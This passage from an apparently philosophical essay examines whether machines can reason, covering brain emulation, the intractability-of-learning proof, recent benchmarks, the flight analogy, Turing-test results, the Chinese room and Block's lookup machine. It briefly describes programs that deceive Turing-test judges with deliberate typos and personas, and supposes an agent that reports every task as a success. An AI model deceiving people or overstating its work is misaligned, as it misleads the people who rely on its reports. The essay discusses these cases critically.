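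The timing of intelligence on Earth provides more evidence. A step in evolution is "hard" if it would normally take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. The chance of completing n hard steps in time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. Intelligence appeared about four fifths of the way through the Earth's habitable period. If it required n hard steps, then of all the planets where intelligence ever evolves, only about 0.8ⁿ would have it this early. That fraction is an unremarkable 21 per cent for seven steps, but about one in five billion for a hundred. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that our ancestors could not have completed hundreds of hard steps by luck, and that they probably completed at most one in the six million years since they separated from the ancestors of chimpanzees. The physicist Brandon Carter drew the less encouraging conclusion that intelligence does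 not usually evolve quickly, because if it did, we should expect to find ourselves much earlier in the Earth's history.

They conclude that the Self-Indication Assumption strongly supports the claim that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve, while the Self-Sampling Assumption gives mixed results, with perhaps moderate support. This removes much of the objection's force against step 1. Step 2 still needs a reason to think that engineers can match what evolution did, and they point out that this reason has to come from outside the argument.

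Engineers might try to produce intelligence by simulating evolution on a computer rather than designing it themselves. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power it would take to simulate a billion years of nervous systems evolving in one year. They put the number of neurons alive at any time, counting insects and all other animals, at about 10²⁵. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 operations per second, so the total would be 10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 10³, or 10³⁷ operations per second. Their range for cruder and more detailed models was 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10¹⁶. Engineers could greatly reduce the total by leaving out whatever has nothing to do with intelligence, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce it by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵. They doubted that the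 reduction would be enough.

### Copying the brain

Emulation doesn't require searching for a design, because brains already exist. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reviews how far researchers have got. It defines emulation more strictly than Chalmers does, requiring a model to produce the brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. For example, a language model trained on a woman's diary might imitate her style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably invent something. An emulation of her brain would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

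*Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 300 neurons, is the obvious place to start. Researchers published a map of its wiring in 1986, after fifteen years of tracing neurons by hand through thousands of thin slices. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has built a model worm that can crawl. The model's nervous system sends signals to its body but receives none back. Unlike real worms, it doesn't yet follow smells, seek out comfortable temperatures or learn. BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, 38 years after the map was published, combines the nervous system with a body and surroundings, and reproduces some simple sensory responses and the worm's zigzag movement.

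Work on the fruit fly has gone faster. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring map of an adult female's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In the same year Philip Shiu, who also co-wrote the 2025 review, and his colleagues turned the map into a working model. Each model neuron adds up its inputs over time and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The strength of a connection depends on the number of synapses between the two cells, and whether it excites or inhibits the second cell depends on which chemical the first is predicted to release. When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons would respond and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. It also reproduced the circuit that makes a fly groom its antennae. But the model has no body and cannot learn.

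Researchers have mapped only a small piece of the mouse brain. The MICrONS project published its map of a cubic millimetre of visual cortex in 2025. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses and makes up about 0.2 per cent of the brain. Before slicing the tissue, the scientists had recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos. They also trained an artificial neural network on recordings of this kind, which could predict how the cells would respond to new videos and to unfamiliar types of image. The network learned from the cells' activity instead of copying their wiring, so by the stricter definition it is a simulation, not an emulation.

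A wiring diagram shows which cells in a brain connect, but it omits a lot that affects what the brain does. Researchers make the diagram with electron microscopes, which reveal little about the receptors at each synapse or the channels in each cell's membrane. These help determine how strongly one cell affects another. The diagram also doesn't show how connections change as the animal learns. In the worm, Francesco Randi and his colleagues activated neurons directly and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't follow the routes that the wiring suggested, because neurons also release chemicals that affect other cells without passing through a synapse. Nobody knows which of these details an emulation needs.

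Recording a living brain could supply some of the missing information, but it is harder than mapping a dead one. Researchers can take years to slice and photograph preserved tissue, but they have to record activity while the animal is alive. They have not yet recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal at once with enough detail to pick out individual signals. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest learning from small animals how structure determines activity, then using that knowledge to fill in the missing information about larger ones.

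Mapping neurons has become much cheaper. Reconstructing one cost an estimated $16,500 for the original worm map and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At that price, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. Storing the images would take more than two billion terabytes. None of this refutes Chalmers's premise that people will be able to emulate a brain, since he allowed centuries. But existing models reproduce feeding, grooming and crawling, and nobody has emulated an animal's ability to solve an unfamiliar problem, let alone a person's.

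### Skill without rules

For several decades, most researchers in artificial intelligence ignored the details of the brain and tried to write reasoning down as a program. Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that they would never capture ordinary human skill this way.

Suppose an instructor tells a learner driver to stay two seconds behind the car in front. This is too close on an icy road and makes no sense in a queue at a junction. The instructor can add an exception for ice, but the learner then has to judge when a road counts as icy. A rule for judging that would have exceptions too. Dreyfus thought that people avoid this endless series of rules because skill does not ultimately rest on rules. An experienced driver sees at once that she should slow down. Her body, purposes and years of practice make the relevant features of the road stand out to her. If someone asks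 for her rules, she may give the ones she learned as a beginner, although she no longer drives by them.

Events gave him considerable support. In the 1980s, companies built "expert systems" by interviewing specialists and storing their knowledge as hundreds or thousands of rules. Some were useful in narrow fields, but they coped badly with cases their designers had not foreseen.

Turing had discussed a similar argument in 1950. He agreed that nobody could write rules for what a person should do in every situation, such as when a traffic light shows red and green together. But he distinguished rules of conduct, like "Stop if you see red lights", from laws of behaviour, which describe how a person's body reacts, like "if you pinch him he will squeak". Laws of behaviour might completely determine what someone does even if he follows no complete set of rules of conduct, and failing to find such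 laws would not prove they didn't exist. As an example, Turing had written a short program that answered any sixteen-digit number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict the next one.

This is a good reply to someone who says that people cannot be machines, but it doesn't help a programmer who has to write down what a skilled driver knows, the difficulty Dreyfus emphasized. Turing himself suggested that the programmer build a machine like a child's mind and teach it. He expected that its teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it.

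Engineers eventually succeeded with a version of this. In supervised learning, which *The New Associationism* (2026) treats as the central method of modern artificial intelligence, each training example comes with the right answer. Nobody tells the network how to recognise a face. The computer that runs it follows exact rules, but they are rules for multiplying and adding numbers, not for recognising faces. In Turing's terms, they are more like laws of behaviour than rules of conduct. So Dreyfus was largely right that people can't write skill down as rules, but machines can acquire a good deal of skill without anyone doing so.

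Dreyfus and his brother Stuart accepted in 1988 that networks might avoid his original objection, but raised another. Any set of examples is compatible with many generalisations, and a network might learn the ones that people find sensible only if it were enough like a person, perhaps even in its body and needs. This worry persists. *The New Associationism* treats today's systems as possible models of human learning, but grants that they train on vastly more data than any person encounters and fail in ways that people do not.

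### A proof that learning is intractable

Van Rooij and colleagues claim to have proved that nobody can, in practice, produce human-like cognition by learning from data. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants a program that behaves as people do. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation, s, with something a person might do in it, b. Both are strings of 0s and 1s, and n is the length of the string that describes a situation. In each situation, some set of behaviours B_s, out of all the possible behaviours B, counts as human-like. Dr Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than a given limit, for which

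Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the probability that a random choice of behaviour would be human-like, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program has to beat it. This margin can be very small, as long as it does not shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If n is 100 and the margin is 1/n², the program has to beat random choice by only 0.01 percentage points, so if two out of ten behaviours are human-like, a success rate of 20.01 per cent is enough. Her method doesn't have to find such a program every time, provided its chance of success is not negligible either.

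The other generous assumptions are that human thought is a kind of computation, the data contain no errors, a suitable program exists, and Dr Ingenia may use any learning method, including those nobody has invented yet. The question is whether any method is tractable, meaning that the time it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of n. If n is 100, n³ is a million steps, which a computer can do in an instant, but 2ⁿ is more than 10³⁰ steps.

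They use a different problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, to prove that no method is tractable. You receive strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that either a short, efficient program predicts every label or no program that short does noticeably better than tossing a coin. You have to say which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is intractable, given the usual assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast solutions.

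If Dr Ingenia had a fast method, you could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. You would give it the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, then test the resulting program on new strings. If the program got 5,600 out of 10,000 right, you could be confident that the labels were predictable. If it got about 5,000 right, and so did the programs from many more attempts, you could be confident that the labels weren't predictable. But Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, so Dr Ingenia has no fast method.

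Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any systems people build in the next few decades will be "decoys", which resemble human minds in easy tests but differ from them in an enormous number of situations. They apply this conclusion to language and reasoning as well as to cognition as a whole. They also reject the claim that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, but they grant that a machine with human cognition is possible in principle, and they do not deny that the mind is a kind of computation.

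Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that D means different things in the story and the proof. D contains human behaviour in the story, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can efficiently sample from, because the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance don't have to have anything to do with people. Dr Ingenia's method might work on human behaviour but fail on those strings, and then you couldn't use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

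He supports this by replacing human behaviour in the proof with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled with what they show. If the proof worked for human behaviour, it would work equally well for ImageNet, so learning to label those photographs would be intractable. But a neural network learned to do this well in 2012. The proof would even apply to sorting pictures by whether their average brightness is above a certain level, which is trivial.

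The proof does show that no method can efficiently learn everything that a computer can efficiently generate. Computer scientists already knew this in outline. Turing's program for answering numbers was an informal example, and modern cryptography depends on functions that scramble their inputs so thoroughly that examples don't help predict the next output. Human behaviour has much more structure than the outputs of these functions. A person's chess moves, for example, nearly always obey the rules.

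Someone might try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can also carry out scrambling procedures with pencil and paper. Guerzhoy answers that if the examples include the written working, the learning problem may become much easier. If they leave it out, the problem becomes unnatural, like having to predict a coded message without the secret key. A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, which is a learning system's tendency to prefer some generalisations to others. The networks that succeeded on ImageNet, for example, had a design that suited photographs. Nobody has found or ruled out an equally suitable design for learning to think as people do.

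This reply seems to me decisive against the proof as it stands.

It does not show that learning will succeed, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it will. His opponents are still right that nobody has justified the word "inevitable". But even a sound version of the proof would concern only whether a machine resembles people, and a machine could fall short of Dr Ingenia's standard by reasoning better than people do. For example, many people would infer rain from a cancelled match, but the five-cell circuit never does, so in that situation it reasons correctly and fails to be human-like.

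### What machines do now

Without a proof either way, the best evidence is what learned systems can do, which has changed quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of how well machines handle unfamiliar problems, released *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026. It places a player in game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the environments, but at release no leading model scored above 0.5 per cent. In September the foundation reported, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, that Astra had scored 62.7 per cent.

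On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same test with a different harness, the software that connects a model to its task. This harness used features that OpenAI designed for managing the information the model works with. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models, and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. Russell's bounded optimality applies to the whole program a machine runs, which would include the harness, so on that view the two scores belong to two different agents that share a model.

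Other tests measure the length of the tasks a machine can complete, based on how long they take people. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds in half its attempts. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put that length at 16 hours or more for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It warns that it can't reliably measure anything longer with its current tasks.

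These results are strong evidence against the view that learned systems can only repeat what they have seen. A system that works out the goal of an unfamiliar game and then reaches it is doing much of what practical rationality requires, at least by a behavioural measure. But no finite set of scores could contradict the theorem about Dr Ingenia, because the theorem concerns how difficulty grows as situations become more complex.

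METR's results provide less evidence about theoretical rationality. Imagine two systems that each complete half of a set of 16-hour tasks. One reports which of its answers it doubts, and is usually right to doubt them, while the other reports every task as a success. METR's measure would give them the same result, although only the first has beliefs about its work that fit the evidence. To tell them apart, a tester would have to record their confidence as well as their answers.

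Success in a test is also defined in advance, even when the player has to discover the definition, but in research it often isn't. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two papers are a small sample, and both models are older than Astra. Human researchers also have their work rejected, often without being irrational. To judge how rational the agents were, we would need to know how confident they were in their results and whether their evidence justified that confidence.

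## The analogy with artificial flight, and whether artificial thinking is real thinking

If a machine could solve every problem that a person can, some people would still say it was only imitating thought. Researchers in artificial intelligence often answer by pointing to aeroplanes. An aeroplane has no feathers and doesn't flap its wings, but nobody says it only imitates flying.

Yazdani and Whitby (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence: building birds out of beer cans*, used the comparison with flight against John Searle, who had ridiculed the idea that a computer built out of old beer cans must have a mind if it runs the right program. They wanted artificial intelligence to become a science like aerodynamics, with general laws of intelligence that hold for both people and machines. Whitby later used the analogy to criticize the imitation game. He thought researchers who copied people were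 building intellectual statues when the world needed intellectual tools.

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, Hayes and Ford (1995) compared trying to make a machine pass for human with gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane. In the best-known version of the analogy, Russell and Norvig remark in their textbook that aeronautical engineers do not define their goal as making machines that fly so exactly like pigeons that they can fool other pigeons.

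Set out as an argument, the analogy runs:

1. Flight is a function. Whether a thing flies depends on what it does, not on its materials or ancestry.
2. General principles explain how anything performs this function.
3. A machine can satisfy those principles without feathers or flapping.
4. Intelligence is like flight in these respects.
5. Therefore a machine can be intelligent without the peculiar features of human beings.

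Few people would dispute the argument's claims about flight, so it depends on step 4. *Artificial Flight and Other Myths*, by the web comic Dresden Codak, defends that step with a joke. A puffin with a doctorate defines true flight as feathered locomotion with flapping wings, which excludes bats and insects. He doubts that any machine will pass the "Tern Test" by convincing an average bird that the machine is also a bird. Even if someone built a perfect wing, he says, the essence of flight might lie deeper, in the cells. The joke shows how a definition can favour whoever writes it, but it works because readers already know that aeroplanes fly. Someone who doubts that machines think can find it funny and still deny that the two cases are alike.

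### What the Wright brothers learned from birds

Hayes and Ford argue that flight advanced once inventors stopped imitating nature. They say the Wright brothers separated the problems of power, lift and control, solved them one at a time, and used unnatural devices such as box kites and launch catapults. Ford (2019) repeated in a talk that the brothers asked about lift and stability rather than flapping or feathers.

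This is only partly right. In May 1900 Wilbur Wright explained his plans in a letter to Octave Chanute, an engineer who had experimented with gliders (*Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*). He wrote that a buzzard tipped over by a gust levels itself by twisting the tip of one wing upward and the other downward, and that his own machine would use this "torsion principle". In his notebook from about that September, *Observations on Soaring*, he noted that buzzards, which hold their wings in a shallow V, found it harder to keep their balance in strong winds than eagles and hawks, which hold theirs level.

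Wilbur also told Chanute what he thought had gone wrong for Otto Lilienthal, the German pioneer who died in a gliding accident in 1896. Lilienthal had studied birds closely and balanced his gliders by shifting his weight. Wilbur objected that birds have more energetic ways of recovering their balance, so on this point he thought Lilienthal's gliders were not enough like birds.

The idea for the machinery came instead from a cardboard box. According to the Smithsonian Institution's *Wing Warping*, Wilbur was talking to a customer in the brothers' bicycle shop while playing with an empty inner-tube box. When he pressed two opposite corners, the other two moved, one up and one down, while the box otherwise kept its shape. He saw that wires might twist a pair of wings in the same way, and the brothers designed a kite to try it in the summer of 1899.

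It is less clear whether birds gave them the idea. *Flying* magazine relates Wilbur's story that the brothers discovered the method while watching a flight of pigeons, which counts slightly against Russell and Norvig's remark. But The Henry Ford's *What if bicycles held the secret to human flight* says that watching birds never gave the brothers the "aha!" moment they hoped for. Callander (1989), in *The Critical Twist*, records that Orville later couldn't think of anything original they had learned from birds. Orville compared learning from birds to learning magic from a magician, since you notice how the trick works only after you know what to look for. Callander adds that the brothers might have learned the method from other people. Wilbur had read Étienne-Jules Marey's description of how birds use their wings, and Chanute had helped the French inventor Louis-Pierre Mouillard patent a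 wing-twisting system in 1897.

Wilbur's letter is better evidence than Orville's memory, because Wilbur wrote it years before the brothers had to defend their patent in court. But he wrote it after the kite, so it can't show whether the buzzards suggested the idea or only confirmed it.

Inventors had also learned from the shape of birds' wings. Smithsonian Magazine's *How We Lifted Flight from Bird Evolution* (2020) credits gliding birds with inspiring curved fixed wings, although it agrees with Hayes and Ford that flapping was a stumbling block. The Wrights took the idea of twisting wingtips from birds, but Peter Weiss explains in *Science News* that designers later replaced them with movable panels because faster and heavier aircraft needed stiff wings.

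Inventors failed when they copied a bird's parts, but the Wrights succeeded by using wires to reproduce something a bird does to keep its balance. For artificial intelligence, this suggests studying people to learn which problems a thinker has to solve, without assuming that a machine needs the same parts to solve them.

### Is there an aerodynamics of thought?

Aerodynamics is what justifies treating a gull and a glider as examples of the same thing. In the Wrights' day, engineers calculated the lift on a wing with the formula

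L = k × A × V² × C

Here L is the lift in pounds, A is the area of the wing in square feet, and V is the speed of the air in miles per hour. C depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind, and k is a constant for air. Engineers had long taken k to be 0.005. The Wright brothers found that their early gliders produced less lift than expected, and concluded that k was closer to 0.0033.

Suppose a wing has an area of 300 square feet and a C of 0.5, and the air meets it at 25 miles an hour. With the old constant, the formula predicts about 469 pounds of lift, and with the new one about 309. An inventor who trusted the old figure would wrongly expect this wing to carry a glider and pilot weighing 400 pounds. The formula contains nothing about feathers or cloth, and an engineer can use it to discover the problem before anyone tries to fly.

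Hayes and Ford think computer science supplies the corresponding theory for thought. It does supply some general laws, such as Turing's result that no program can identify every program that will run forever. But the laws it has proved about intelligence mostly describe what no machine can do, which is of limited help in designing one that reasons well.

The formal standards of rationality, such as expected utility and bounded optimality, are as general as aerodynamics, since neither refers to people. But they define success without explaining how to achieve it. An airline might similarly define the best aircraft as the one that carries the most passengers per litre of fuel. That definition is also general, but an engineer couldn't work out the shape of the wing from it alone. An aerodynamics of thought would have to connect a system's design to how well it reasons.

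Researchers have found a few regularities of this kind. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and his colleagues at DeepMind, an AI company, published a formula that estimates how well a language model will predict text from the number of its weights and the amount of text it trains on. The formula is something like the tables the Wrights compiled from their wind tunnel. Engineers can use it to help decide how large a model to build, but not to predict which problems the model will be able to solve.

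Researchers may not need a full theory to build a reasoning machine. The Wrights relied on experiments, and when they flew, mathematicians were only beginning to explain why wings lift. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, a 1901 lecture, Wilbur compared flying with riding a difficult horse. Studying the horse from a fence is safer, he said, but getting on produces more good riders. Hayes and Ford observe that aerodynamics progressed quickly only after researchers had flying machines to experiment on.

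The missing theory is a bigger problem for step 4. We know that gulls and gliders stay up for the same reasons because one theory covers both. We can still only conjecture that the same is true of thinking in people and machines. Banerjee (2025), in *When Planes Fly Better than Birds*, generally accepts the analogy but worries that it may mislead, because well-understood physical laws govern flight, whereas intelligence is more closely tied to goals, values and contexts.

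Rationality avoids part of this worry, because we judge it taking the agent's goals as given. Aircraft, too, are good or bad only for some purpose, and a crop duster would make a poor airliner. But everyone agrees that both fly, while people don't agree on a comparable minimum for thinking.

### Perching in a tree

The roboticist Rodney Brooks heard the flight analogy so often that he published two replies to it in 2018. In the first, *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*, he accepts that a machine may not need to think much like a person, but points out that aeroplanes haven't given us everything that birds have. They carry us faster and further than a mechanical bird would, but we still can't fly up from the ground and perch in a tall tree, and he thinks it would not be all bad if our way of flying were a little more like a bird's.

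Hayes and Ford had made the same admission, doubting that an aeroplane would ever land on a branch. Engineers have since made some progress. In 2021 researchers at Stanford University described a small drone that could land on branches and grip them. They had given it legs like a peregrine falcon's, so in this case copying a bird more closely helped a machine do more of what birds do.

This shows that flight is a collection of abilities, and that imitation helps with some more than others. A bird's feet suit branches, so a machine that has to use branches may need something like them. Brooks argues that, similarly, much of what we want from intelligent machines involves people. He proposes replacing the imitation game with tests such as looking after an old man at home for many years. The robot would have to work out what the man meant as he lost his words, and judge when to tell his children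 something he wanted to keep private.

To do this, a robot would need to know a great deal about people, but it wouldn't necessarily have to be like them. A good vet can tell from small signs that a dog is in pain, and her knowledge of dogs doesn't make her mind any more like a dog's. The case of the falcon's legs doesn't establish the further claim that some things about people can be known only by something that feels as they do.

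Shortly before the Wrights flew, Lord Kelvin and others declared heavier-than-air flight impossible. Brooks thinks inventors already had nearly enough lift and power, and lacked only a way to control the machine. People tell him that artificial intelligence may likewise be a single idea away. His second reply is that it lacks at least a hundred things as important as control was to flight.

He describes many abilities that machines did not have in 2018, but engineers may not need a new idea for each one. When they trained larger networks to predict text, the networks also got better at translating, summarising and programming, although nobody had worked out a separate method for each. Other abilities may not come so easily. For example, a system that has read about thousands of old men still has to learn the habits of a particular one, and keep learning as he changes.

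In *An Analogy For The State Of AI* (2020), Brooks compared current AI systems to aeroplanes and human-level intelligence to the Moon. He expected current systems to transform the world. But engineers can't reach the Moon by improving aeroplanes, and he thought human-level intelligence would likewise take the equivalent of rockets. He admits that he held this belief first and then looked for an analogy to fit it. Others use the history of flight to predict that human-level intelligence is close. Since the same history can illustrate both forecasts, it is not much evidence for either.

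### Machines that learned by imitation

The idea that machines cannot hold a conversation is at least as old as René Descartes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* quotes his claim that a machine could never put words together as we do to declare our thoughts. Hayes and Ford made the weaker claim that human conversation might always be beyond computers. They argued that this would not mean artificial intelligence had failed, because the imitation game is a bad goal anyway.

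Critics of the Turing test have compared it to an experiment designed to detect nothing, which psychology students learn not to attempt. If an interrogator can't tell a machine from a person, the machine may have the right abilities, or the interrogator may have asked the wrong questions. The test also rewards deception. In one competition, the winning program sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then backspaced and corrected it at human speed. Some judges in that competition decided that a woman was a machine because she wrote long, informative paragraphs. The test also excludes animals such as dogs, which could never pass it but plainly have some intelligence.

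Language models have since won a version of the game. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (not Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* comment) ran the March 2025 test that GPT-4.5 won. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people who take part in online studies for pay. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then judged which was the person. The researchers publicly committed to their methods and analysis before they began.

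Some of the programs had instructions to adopt the persona of a rather shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. If interrogators couldn't tell a program from a person, they would choose the program as the human about half the time.

| Program | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with the persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, with the persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, without it | 38% |
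| GPT-4.5, without it | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without it | 21% |

Interrogators' accuracy against Llama 3.1 with the persona was close enough to 50 per cent that chance could explain the difference. Against GPT-4.5 with its persona, they were right only 27 per cent of the time, well below the 70 per cent in Turing's forecast.

These figures count against one of Hayes and Ford's complaints, that the game can test only for complete success, because a program that rose from 20 to 40 per cent would clearly have improved at something. But the figures support their complaint about deception. GPT-4.5 did twice as well with the persona as without it, and nobody would conclude that a paragraph of instructions had doubled its intelligence. ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly rearranges the user's remarks into questions, did about as well as GPT-4o, which can write working software. The ranking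 therefore reveals very little about how well these programs reason.

Hayes and Ford's advice to give up imitation has held up less well than their criticism of the imitation game. Language models learn mainly by predicting what people wrote, which is imitation on an enormous scale. To build an aeroplane this way, engineers would have to record the paths of millions of birds and adjust a machine until it flew similar paths. Nobody achieved flight by that method, but imitation worked for conversation, so the history of flight was a poor guide in this case.

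The analogy still holds as a claim about mechanisms. A language model imitates what people produce without copying the brain that produces it, so if the model converses well, that is some evidence for step 5. Its developers also usually train it further on mathematics or programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and reward whatever steps lead to a right answer. This further training is more like testing wings in a wind tunnel than copying birds.

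But language models depend on people much more than aeroplanes depend on birds. If every bird had vanished in 1904, aeroplanes would have gone on flying and improving by the same principles. Without human writing, nobody could have trained the language models we have. Their success shows that a system very unlike a brain can learn to reason by training on a record of human reasoning. It is weaker evidence that a machine could learn to reason by general principles alone.

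### An aeroplane or a flight simulator

A pilot who crosses the Atlantic in a flight simulator never leaves the building. Searle thinks that computers likewise only simulate thinking. He observes that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched.

Some simulations, however, do produce the real thing. If a laptop simulates a pocket calculator and the simulated calculator adds 17 and 25, the answer is 42, which is as useful as the same answer from a physical calculator. A program that simulates a chess player plays chess. Simulated rain isn't real rain because rain is a physical substance, but a sum depends only on the numbers being added, so it is the same whatever computes it.

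Reasoning seems to resemble arithmetic in this respect, at least when we judge it by what it achieves. Engineers test an autopilot, the computer that steers an aircraft, by connecting it to a flight simulator. It receives simulated readings of height and speed, calculates that the nose is too low and sends a command to raise it. If engineers install the same computer in a real aircraft and it receives the same readings, it does the same calculation and the aircraft climbs. The autopilot was therefore really calculating during the test, even though the flight was simulated.

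Searle could accept all this. He objects that the autopilot doesn't understand what height is, and that no amount of calculation will make it understand.

### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, was responding to programs by Roger Schank that answered questions about simple stories. A course text in the MIT Open Learning Library gives one of his examples. A man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. Did he eat it? The story doesn't say, but people infer that he didn't, and Schank's programs could give similar answers. Some researchers claimed that such programs literally understood the stories. Searle's argument against them goes roughly like this:

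1. Searle, who reads no Chinese, sits in a locked room. He receives batches of Chinese writing which, though he doesn't know it, contain background information about restaurants, a story, and questions about the story.
2. A rule book in English tells him which shapes to pass out of the room in response to the shapes he has received.
3. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from those of a native speaker.
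4. He does not understand a word of the story, the questions or his own answers.
5. A computer that runs the same program does nothing that he doesn't do.
6. Therefore running the program is not enough for understanding.

The most common objection is the systems reply. Searle is only one part of the system that answers the questions, along with the rule book and the paper he writes on. Nobody expects a single nerve cell to understand English, so his ignorance doesn't show that the whole system fails to understand Chinese. Searle responded by imagining that he memorises the rules, does all the calculations in his head and leaves the room. The whole system is now inside him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese.

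Defenders of the systems reply say that two systems would then be using Searle's brain. He has no idea when asked in English whether the man ate the hamburger, but a sensible answer comes out of his mouth when he is asked in Chinese. What is true of the English speaker may not be true of the other system, just as one program on a computer may be able to find the answer when another can't. Searle finds it absurd that a person could contain a second understander he knows nothing about. That is certainly strange, but so is the case he imagines. Running a language model with 100 billion weights takes roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications for each word or part of a word. At one calculation a second, without sleep, Searle would need more than 6,000 years to produce each one. Our intuitions about what a man with a rule book could understand come from much smaller rule books, and may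 not be reliable here.

This shows that step 6 doesn't follow from step 4 without the further premise that nothing in the room could understand Chinese unless Searle did. It doesn't prove that the system understands.

According to the robot reply, the room lacks contact with the world. If the computer controlled a robot with cameras and arms, its symbol for "hamburger" would be connected to hamburgers. Searle pointed out that the reply concedes that a program alone is not enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot's head. Some of the symbols he receives now come from a camera, and some he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before.

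Searle is right that the man inside the robot wouldn't understand, but the robot reply is better when combined with the systems reply, because the claim is then that the whole robot might understand. The five-cell circuit with its rain sensor suggested that a connection to the world can at least favour one reading of a symbol over another. Searle and his critics disagree about whether enough such connections would add up to understanding, and the thought experiment doesn't settle the question.

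Searle accepts that a machine can think, since he considers the brain a machine, and he allows that some other material might have the same power to produce a mind. A commentary published with his paper raised the question of how he would recognise a mind made of silicon. He would need an abstract account of what it had in common with ours. Such an account would do for thought what aerodynamics does for flight, and Searle needs it as much as Hayes and Ford do.

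Searle's argument is about understanding and doesn't show that a machine can't act rationally. Suppose that the Chinese messages are reports from a warehouse and the replies are orders for stock. The rules are as good as in Searle's original case, so the room orders umbrellas before the rainy season, cancels an order when a supplier goes bankrupt and keeps the warehouse in profit. By the behavioural measure, the room is practically rational. Searle can't say that it would start making mistakes, because step 3 assumes that it performs as well as someone who understands. If his thought experiment is coherent, then rational behaviour doesn't require understanding, and someone could build a machine that acts rationally whether or not it has a mind.

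### A machine that looks everything up

In 1981 another philosopher, Ned Block, used the machine that stores every possible conversation to attack the behavioural measure itself. He imagined programmers who set out to win an hour-long imitation game by brute force. They list every first message an interrogator could type and choose a sensible reply to each. They do the same for every message that could come next, and continue until the machine's memory holds every possible hour-long conversation. When someone types to it, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and sends the next line.

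The machine would answer sensibly whatever anyone typed, so it has the right dispositions as well as the right behaviour. Yet Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. If it makes a clever joke, the programmers thought of the joke, and the machine only retrieves it. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it, so two programs might say the same things even though only one of them is intelligent. Unlike Searle, he didn't need to claim that computers lack some special power.

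No one could build Block's machine. If an interrogator had only a thousand remarks to choose from at each turn, a conversation of thirty turns would have 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, possible sequences of remarks, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. This doesn't refute Block, because he wanted to show what the word "intelligent" means, and a concept can exclude a machine that will never exist.

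A language model with 100 billion weights fits in a few hundred gigabytes of storage, so it can't store a reply to every conversation it might have, as Block's machine does. It has to compute most of its replies from its weights instead. It may have memorised many phrases and some whole answers, but if it does well across a wide range of unfamiliar problems, we can be confident that it isn't doing so by looking up stored replies. For real machines, then, success on varied enough problems is evidence about how they work inside, though it doesn't show that they work as we do.

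Judged by rational action, Block's machine would succeed for exactly an hour. A client who followed its investment advice would do as well as the client of a thoughtful adviser. Bounded optimality gives us a reason to disregard the machine whether or not it thinks. No computer we could build has enough memory to run its program, so it isn't among the programs we could choose.

### Synthetic and simulated diamonds

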